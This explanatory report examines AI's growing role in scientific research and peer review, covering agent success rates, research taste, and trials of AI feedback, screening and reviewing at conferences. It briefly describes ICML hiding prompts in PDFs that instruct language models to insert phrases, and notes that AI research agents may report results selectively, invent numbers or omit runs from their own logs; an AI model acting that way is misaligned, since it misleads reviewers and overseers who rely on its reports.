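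Agents fail more often on longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If agents had a constant chance of failing in each hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual drop was smaller, which may mean that researchers hand over long tasks only when they expect them to go well. The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could also explain some of the improvement since March.

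Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Anthropic publishes a similar index, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, so people still gave the instructions. The exact share is uncertain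 because Claude also did the ratings.

The present division of labour shown in the figures may not last. In interviews, OpenAI's staff still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

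### Choosing better and being entitled to choose

People who say that humans should choose the questions may mean that humans choose better than machines, or that humans are entitled to choose however good machines become. Evidence could overturn only the first claim, because the second is not a prediction about what machines will do.

Professional bodies use similar language to predict that some work will stay human and to demand that it does. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a summary of a report from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which predicts that human expertise in identifying promising questions, providing key ideas and developing understanding "will remain essential". Brune and van Erven write in a Dutch draft that the responsibility for understanding a result, judging its value and standing behind it has to "remain human".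 Better models could prove the Academy's forecast wrong within a few years, but they couldn't refute the Dutch draft's claim, because it is a demand rather than a prediction.

People probably still choose better than AI when the question is open-ended, as *IdeaTaste* and METR's test of evaluation designs suggest. But a trained model beat experts at the narrower task of picking the method that would score higher. None of these tests shows which questions would have proved fruitful over several years.

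Some people who see a gap today expect it to close. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, points out that models have not yet developed conceptually new theories, but predicts that they will, probably "sooner rather than later". Universities and funders would therefore be unwise to rely on arrangements that work only while people have better taste than machines.

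Researchers could measure the gap relatively quickly in mathematics. Experts and an AI system could each nominate 200 questions, and a model could try to answer all of them. Mathematicians who did not know where each question came from would then judge which answers deserved study, and check a few years later which ones other people had used. In medicine, a similar test could take decades. Even in mathematics, the AI system could do better than the experts only by proposing questions whose answers people came to value, and to that extent Braverman is right that people are the reference point.

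Scientists' entitlement to choose their own questions is easiest to defend in pure mathematics, where a poor choice wastes time and money but seldom hurts anyone. If machines became much better than scientists at choosing which cancer drugs to test, scientists who still insisted on choosing for themselves would seriously harm patients.

People can also keep the right to choose but stop using it, if they approve whatever an agent suggests. Braverman thinks a community is a credible reference point only if many of its members actively do the work, so even his argument about entitlement requires people who know the subject well.

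### How tools affect what people study

AI can change which questions scientists ask even when scientists still make the choice. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million natural science papers and used a language model to identify those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists collectively studied and 22% less engagement among scientists working on related questions.

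One explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful. Moving to such a topic may be a sensible choice for an individual scientist, who can publish more and attract more citations, but if many do the same, the field as a whole covers less ground.

The study was observational, and scientists with more money, larger teams or more ambition may adopt new tools sooner, which could account for much of the difference in output. Most of the papers also predate language-model agents, so they mainly reflect the effects of older machine-learning methods. Agents might widen the range of topics if they made it cheaper to collect data where little exists. The narrowing of topics is also small. Still, people chose the topics of these papers, so keeping people in charge of the questions does not guarantee variety.

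### Whether people can still learn research taste

Researchers have usually learned which problems are worth working on by doing research. A doctoral student picks a problem, spends months on it and finds out whether it was worth pursuing, with an adviser to explain what went wrong. Hosseini and colleagues worry that people who hand over routine work to AI will lose the skills to check it. Those people may also miss the experience that would have taught them what to work on.

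Some of the ways people learn from one another are already changing. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers may now get faster answers from agents, but they hear less about how experienced colleagues think about a failure. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. If employers made such trades, junior jobs might well be among the first they cut.

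The evidence is better for simpler skills than for research taste. In a field experiment (Bastani et al., 2025), nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised their practice scores by 48%, but once the researchers took it away, these students scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm.

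Experienced people may also lose skills. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. The result also may not carry over to research taste, since choosing a research question, unlike finding a growth, has no right answer.

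AI might help people develop taste in research questions sooner. If a model can produce a decent result within an hour, a doctoral student could see how hundreds of questions turn out instead of a handful. That would be excellent practice for a student who predicted which questions would turn out well and then studied the answers, but much less useful for one who only collected the results.

People can develop taste without doing every part of the work themselves. Bessis got to Theorem 0.5 by seeing that he could rebuild about a dozen classic papers on slightly more general axioms. He probably could not have seen this without knowing those papers well. But he never wrote out the hundreds of pages of details, and a student could probably leave such details to a machine. It is harder to know in advance which parts are safe to leave, because mathematicians sometimes get the idea for a better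 definition from a tedious calculation.

If training did stop producing good judgement, people might not notice for a long time. Suppose careers last 40 years and people join and retire at a steady rate. Ten years after the change, only a quarter of the profession would have had the weaker training, all of them its most junior members. Older colleagues would still choose most of the questions, and by the time the younger ones took over, many of the people who could have taught them would have retired.

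Departments could look for the problem much earlier. They could ask doctoral students to predict which of several open questions will lead to useful mathematics, let a model work on all of them, and compare how accurate the predictions were among students who relied on AI to different degrees during their training.

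## Ways of dividing research assessment between people and machines

Journals and conferences also have to decide how much judgement to hand over to AI. They can use it to advise authors or reviewers, write an extra review, filter submissions, or make the final decision. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) orders these arrangements by how much authority the AI has, and the table does the same.

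| Arrangement | Who reads the paper | Who scores it | Who decides | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback to authors before submission | AI, then human reviewers | Human reviewers | Editor or chairs | Authors |
| AI feedback to reviewers | Human reviewers, while AI checks their reports | Human reviewers | Editor or chairs | Each reviewer, for their own report |
| Labelled AI review beside human ones | Human reviewers and AI | Human reviewers | Editor or chairs | Reviewers for their own reports, but nobody signs the AI's |
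| AI screening | AI reads everything, people read what passes | AI, then people | AI for the papers it turns away, people for the rest | Organisers |
| AI review with an editor deciding | AI and the editor | AI, if anyone | Editor | Editor |
| Full replacement | AI | AI | AI | Unsettled |

The fourth column shows who formally decides, but a person who relies on a machine's account of a paper may have handed more of the decision to the machine than the table shows.

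### Advice to authors

Giving authors private AI feedback before they submit carries little risk, because they can ignore it. In January 2026 Google's Paper Assistant Tool commented on about 4,500 papers before the ICML deadline, usually within about half an hour. Reviewers never saw the comments. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports a survey of authors with 869 replies, in which 92.1% said they would use the tool again. Of the respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had prompted new experiments.

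Google's researchers and the conference's chairs wrote this account of Google's own tool, and most authors did not reply. Still, an author spending an hour repairing a proof is better evidence that the feedback was useful than a satisfaction rating is. Theoretical computer scientists had tried the tool earlier at their conference STOC, and 94% of participants found the feedback helpful, according to ICML. Woodruff promised authors in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the programme committee would not receive the feedback.

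*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports a randomised trial in which AI comments on 31,020 arXiv manuscripts raised the number of revisions within a month by 12.55%. The effect was larger for authors with less access to other feedback, but the absolute change was small. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), which describes the trial, gives an increase of 0.007 revisions per manuscript, or 19.9%, for authors working only in places where English is not the dominant language. That implies a rise from about 3.5 revisions per hundred manuscripts to about 4.2. The trial shows that the feedback caused extra revisions, but these did not necessarily improve the papers.

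### Advice to reviewers

ICLR tried giving the advice to reviewers instead. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial on reviews for the 2025 conference. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a report, an AI system compared it with the paper and looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not meant to suggest new criticisms, and it did not see the scores. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could read its comments, which cost about 50 cents per review.

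The trial selected more than 22,000 reviews at random, and 18,946 of them received feedback, while most of the others needed none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of control reviews, so the feedback probably prompted about 17 revisions per hundred reviews. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

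The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. That figure overstates the effect of the feedback, because reviewers who revise are probably more conscientious already. Across all the selected reviews, including the unrevised ones, the feedback added an average of only 14 words. The trial is also better evidence about clarity than about correctness. A reviewer who has misjudged a paper's importance can follow the advice and make the review more specific without correcting the misjudgement.

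ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for several conferences on language processing, has piloted a tool called REVAS that flags likely problems in reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* warns that the tool can flag reviews that are fine and miss poor ones.

### A ban that many reviewers broke

Reviewers can also use AI on their own, and conferences disagree about whether to allow it. Baumann and colleagues note that ICLR 2026 let reviewers use language models to write reviews, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited this. ACL Rolling Review may bar anyone who submits an AI-generated review from submitting papers in the next cycle. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026, according to Journal Metrics.

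ICML 2026 compared two rules for using language models in peer review. One banned them at every stage. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or to draft the review. Dudík and colleagues randomly selected a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted limited use and moved them to the ban.

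| | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Acceptance rates, scores and confidence were almost identical. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers of each paper, rated the reviews slightly higher under limited use, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for the length of the reviews removed half of that difference. Length can mislead chairs. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding information.

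The trial compared two rules, but many reviewers did not follow theirs. In a later anonymous survey, 165 of the 732 respondents under the ban (22.5%) said they had used a language model anyway. Under the other rule, which allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one use that it explicitly prohibited. Only about 7% of reviewers took the survey, and it excluded anyone the conference had caught, so the true rates may be quite different. But detection software also labelled as human-written only 48% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35% of the reviews by those randomly assigned to limited use.

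On 940 papers that had a reviewer from each of these random groups, the scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). How large an effect of AI use this rules out depends on how many reviewers changed their behaviour because of the rule. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers reported using AI under one rule and 22.5% under the other. If the rule changed the behaviour of 69 reviewers in a hundred, as those answers suggest, its average effect on them was at most about 0.1 points. If it changed the behaviour of only 13 in a hundred, as the detection software suggests, an effect of half a point on each of them would fit the data (0.071/0.13 ≈ 0.55). The trial is therefore good evidence that the choice of rule mattered little, but weaker evidence that AI has no influence on the reviewers who use it.

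ICML's ban on using language models to write reviews also shows how hard such a rule is to enforce. The conference hid prompts in its PDFs that instructed a language model to include two odd phrases in its output. This method flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and ICML rejected 497 papers by the reviewers responsible. A false alarm was very unlikely, but a reviewer could avoid detection by deleting the phrases or not uploading the file.

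Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said the boundary was unclear. Both rules made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, but only 82.6% of those who had used AI said they stood behind all the substantive claims in theirs.

Some respondents wanted conferences to provide a language model and record its use. NeurIPS designed an experiment along these lines for 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, to use a model inside the reviewing site with little guidance, or to use the same model with more structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition applied. The site records every exchange, so the organisers can see what reviewers asked for without relying on their memories. The participants are volunteers who know about the recording, so the organisers cannot learn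 much from the experiment about what people do in secret.

### An extra review and a machine-written summary

AAAI put a labelled AI review alongside the human reviews for its 2026 conference. When Dudík and colleagues asked whether ICML should try the same, 53.9% of respondents supported some kind of pilot and 29.9% opposed one. Most of the supporters wanted it to be optional for authors. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. The two results are compatible, because someone can support a trial without wanting AI reviews to become official.

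AAAI told its reviewers that AI would also summarise their discussion of a paper after it ended, a part of the pilot that drew less attention. People still made every decision, but a chair with dozens of papers may read only the summary, and any objection it leaves out then has no effect.

Many area chairs already work this way by choice. In the ICML survey, 75 of 160 said they had used a language model for their duties. Of those who described their use, almost half had used it to combine the reviewers' views. The conference had given them no specific guidance on using language models. AI may therefore influence decisions most at a stage where the rules require people to decide and where authors cannot see or challenge what the AI wrote.

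### Machines that turn papers away

Screening gives AI authority over research because some papers never reach a person. A clear example is Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for papers with AI first authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three AI reviewers scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who could not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48 papers based on both sets of reviews. The other 174 papers had no human reviewer, and their authors could not reply because the conference had no rebuttal stage.

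The three reviewers applied very different standards. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. On the papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 2.73 points, and GPT-5's by 0.91. In one review, Gemini called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results. Different models would probably have sent different papers to the experts.

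Nobody knows how many good papers the screen rejected. The organisers could have estimated this by sending a random sample of the rejected papers to experts. Even if all 30 papers in a sample had deserved rejection, up to about 10% of the 174 rejected papers could still have been good enough to accept. A conference that uses AI to screen thousands of papers would need a much larger sample, and a new one whenever it changed the model. Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review, but that conferences rarely disclose such uses.

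Screening is safer when a person can quickly check the reason for a rejection, such as an invented reference. But even a very accurate check will wrongly flag many papers with long reference lists. A program that wrongly flags 1% of genuine references will flag at least one in about 39% of honest papers with 50 references (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Agents4Science flagged at least one reference in more than half of its submissions, and posted a notice of concern in each case so that people could look before drawing conclusions.

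### Editors who decide with AI reviews

An editor could also decide based on AI reviews, with few or no human reviewers. The medical journal NEJM AI has moved in this direction with a fast track that combines human and AI review and handles selected papers within seven days, according to the peer review newsletter Scalene (2025). The journal published the prompts and the AI's responses, so outsiders can examine them. Because the journal selects the papers, the fast track's speed does not show how well the process would handle all submissions.

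UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes conditions for wider use of AI. Journals would limit AI to tasks on which they can test it, give authors a right to respond, and leave final judgements to human reviewers. They would also run trials that measure how the process treats novel or risky work, as well as its speed. Perlis, an editor interviewed in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Provides an Editor’s Perspective on the Role of AI* (2026), would similarly let AI check whether a research team followed its protocol but wants people to judge whether the work is innovative.

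King and Worthington provide the strongest evidence for going further. They note that earlier researchers recommended AI only as a supplement to human review, and they think their result could help journals publish faster and reduce hostile exchanges between reviewers and authors. They also warn of "concerning downsides". Researchers they cite worry that AI reviewers may fail to reward novelty, favour famous authors, or breach confidentiality, and that it is unclear who answers for errors. King and Worthington's experiment did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing, which a journal would need to know before dismissing its reviewers. Their result could justify giving every editor an AI report, but not accepting or rejecting papers on that report alone.

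Isaac Kohane of NEJM AI expects AI to write better reviews than most current reviewers. In Kohane, in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*|

In the abstract of a conference talk, Kohane also predicts that checks of accuracy and reproducibility will become routine. Neither prediction requires journals to stop using people. Even at Agents4Science, which was set up to test AI authors and reviewers, the organisers made the final choice of papers.

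Full replacement would also end the learning that reviewers value. Respondents to the ICML survey said that reviewing taught them about unfamiliar subfields and how to write better reviews. Baumann and colleagues would allow full replacement only if AI reviewers preserved a diversity of opinion and resisted manipulation, and only after researchers had settled who is accountable when a review fails.

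### Limiting the power of one review

Most of these proposals try to find the best reviewer for each task. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, 2026) argue that this cannot work for much of what reviewers judge. A reader can check whether a paper reports its methods completely, but errors in the science are harder to find, and nobody can verify novelty or significance by the time the decision is due. Without a right answer to compare against, a venue cannot tell which reviewer, human or machine, judges these things better. Wang and colleagues would therefore limit how much any single judgement can affect the outcome before somebody else has examined it.

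One proposal has four principles. The person or system that writes a criticism should not also turn it into a score or recommendation. Someone independent should check each important judgement before it counts. Authors should be able to challenge a judgement and have it changed. If a judgement influences a decision and later proves poorly supported, the venue should keep a record of what happened.

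Their example has two tracks. In one, AI writes a critique without a score, and people record where they agree, where they disagree and what the critique missed before they form their own view. In the other, people write the critique, and AI assigns the score that fits it best and checks its evidence. A chair sees the results of both tracks and decides. The checks cover whether the evidence supports a criticism, whether the reviewer has understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify its influence on the decision.

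Ordinary review already lets authors and other reviewers dispute a bad judgement. Wang and colleagues reply that such disputes often come after the judgement has shaped the discussion. That is a good reason to check earlier, but the second track also has a weakness. Guo's experiment with the two Claude versions showed that a model that derives a score from a review's text can give a much lower score just because the review lists more faults.

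Wang and colleagues tried the design on one borderline paper, with four human supervisors and one experienced area chair. All four supervisors found it easier to check the AI's critique than to write a review. However, only two chose to consult the manuscript, and it is very hard to notice what a critique has missed without reading the paper. Checking may have seemed easier partly because the other two skipped this step.

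### Reviewing the runs as well as the paper

All these arrangements rely on the paper to give reviewers most of what they need. It is less likely to do so when an AI agent carried out the research, because the authors may not have watched the experiments. Zhang and colleagues found in tests of coding agents that such a paper can contradict its own files and still impress a reviewer that sees only the manuscript.

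A reviewer with access to the code and results can find methods that the agent described but never implemented, and can expose invented numbers by rerunning the code. Neither check shows how many other experiments the agent ran and discarded. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a method that does not work, and each has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the paper reports only that version, its code is correct and a rerun on the same data gives the same number. The reviewer would need a record of the discarded runs to know that the result should meet a stricter threshold, such as 0.25% instead of 5%.

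AI agents can report their best results selectively, as human researchers do, but an agent can try hundreds of versions overnight. The software that runs the agent should record each run automatically, since an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. Even then, authors could delete a whole project and start again with a clean log. Registering the plan before the first run, as medical researchers do for clinical trials, would make that harder.

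Agents4Science asked authors to declare how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from the hypothesis to the writing. In 23.3% of submissions, authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage, compared with 14.9% of accepted papers. Reviewers can use such a declaration to decide where to look, but they can't learn from it what the agent did.

Somebody also has to read the files, which can be far longer than the paper. AI can search them for contradictions, but not yet reliably. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that the best system in one test found 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code. It also reports that no system has rerun the experiments of an entire conference. If a rerun cost $100 on average, covering all 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026 would cost about $2.5 million. Covering only the 6,552 accepted papers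 would cost about $655,000, and a random sample would cost less.

### One submission through a combined process

A venue could combine several of these arrangements, for example to assess a paper in which an AI research system has developed a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays.

The authors first send a draft to an AI tool for private feedback. The manuscript then leaves their control, so they need to know whether the company will keep it or train on it. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* lets reviewers who are allowed to use AI choose models they host themselves or services that do not train on their data, though it says this simplifies the problem. The X-rays and logs need stricter protection because they could identify patients. If the tool and the venue's AI reviewer use the same model, the authors will already have fixed most of the errors that model can detect, so a clean AI review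 later would be weak evidence that no errors remain.

When authors submit a paper with its code and run log, an AI screen checks for missing files and invented references. A staff member must confirm each problem before the venue rejects the paper. Someone who faces hundreds of flags a day may start to confirm them without looking.

Two human reviewers and the AI reviewer then assess the paper separately. The AI checks the statistics and compares the paper with its files. The human reviewers, one of them a radiologist, judge whether the program would be useful in a hospital. They submit their reports before they can see the AI's, so that it does not influence their first impression. A reviewer who is short of time might still paste the paper into a public chatbot, which would breach confidentiality and give the venue a second machine opinion in place of a human one. If the reviewer used a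 model hosted by the venue instead, the paper would stay confidential, but the reviewer's opinion would still not be independent.

The chair then combines the reports into a list of points for the authors. If the AI reviewer found 27 weaknesses, as the newest model in Guo's test typically did, and each took 20 minutes to answer, the authors would need nine hours for that report alone. The chair should therefore read the paper closely enough to mark the few points that could affect the decision, and let the authors ignore the rest. This would largely meet Li's objection about long lists.

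The record doesn't show whether an area chair checked every line of an AI report or approved it unread. The venue could measure how often chairs approve reports unread by adding one false criticism to an AI report for each chair, with the chairs' advance consent, and removing it before the authors see the report. With 1,728 area chairs, the number ICML had in 2026, this would estimate the share who missed the false criticism to within about 2.4 percentage points.

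After the authors reply, the chair makes a decision and states which criticisms determined it. If the authors can show that one of those criticisms was false, a different person reconsiders the decision. The authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including what their agent did, while the reviewers are responsible for their reports and the chair for the decision. The venue must take responsibility for faults in its own AI reviewer, because only the venue can find and reopen the other decisions that the same fault affected. To do that, it must keep a record of which model and instructions produced each report.
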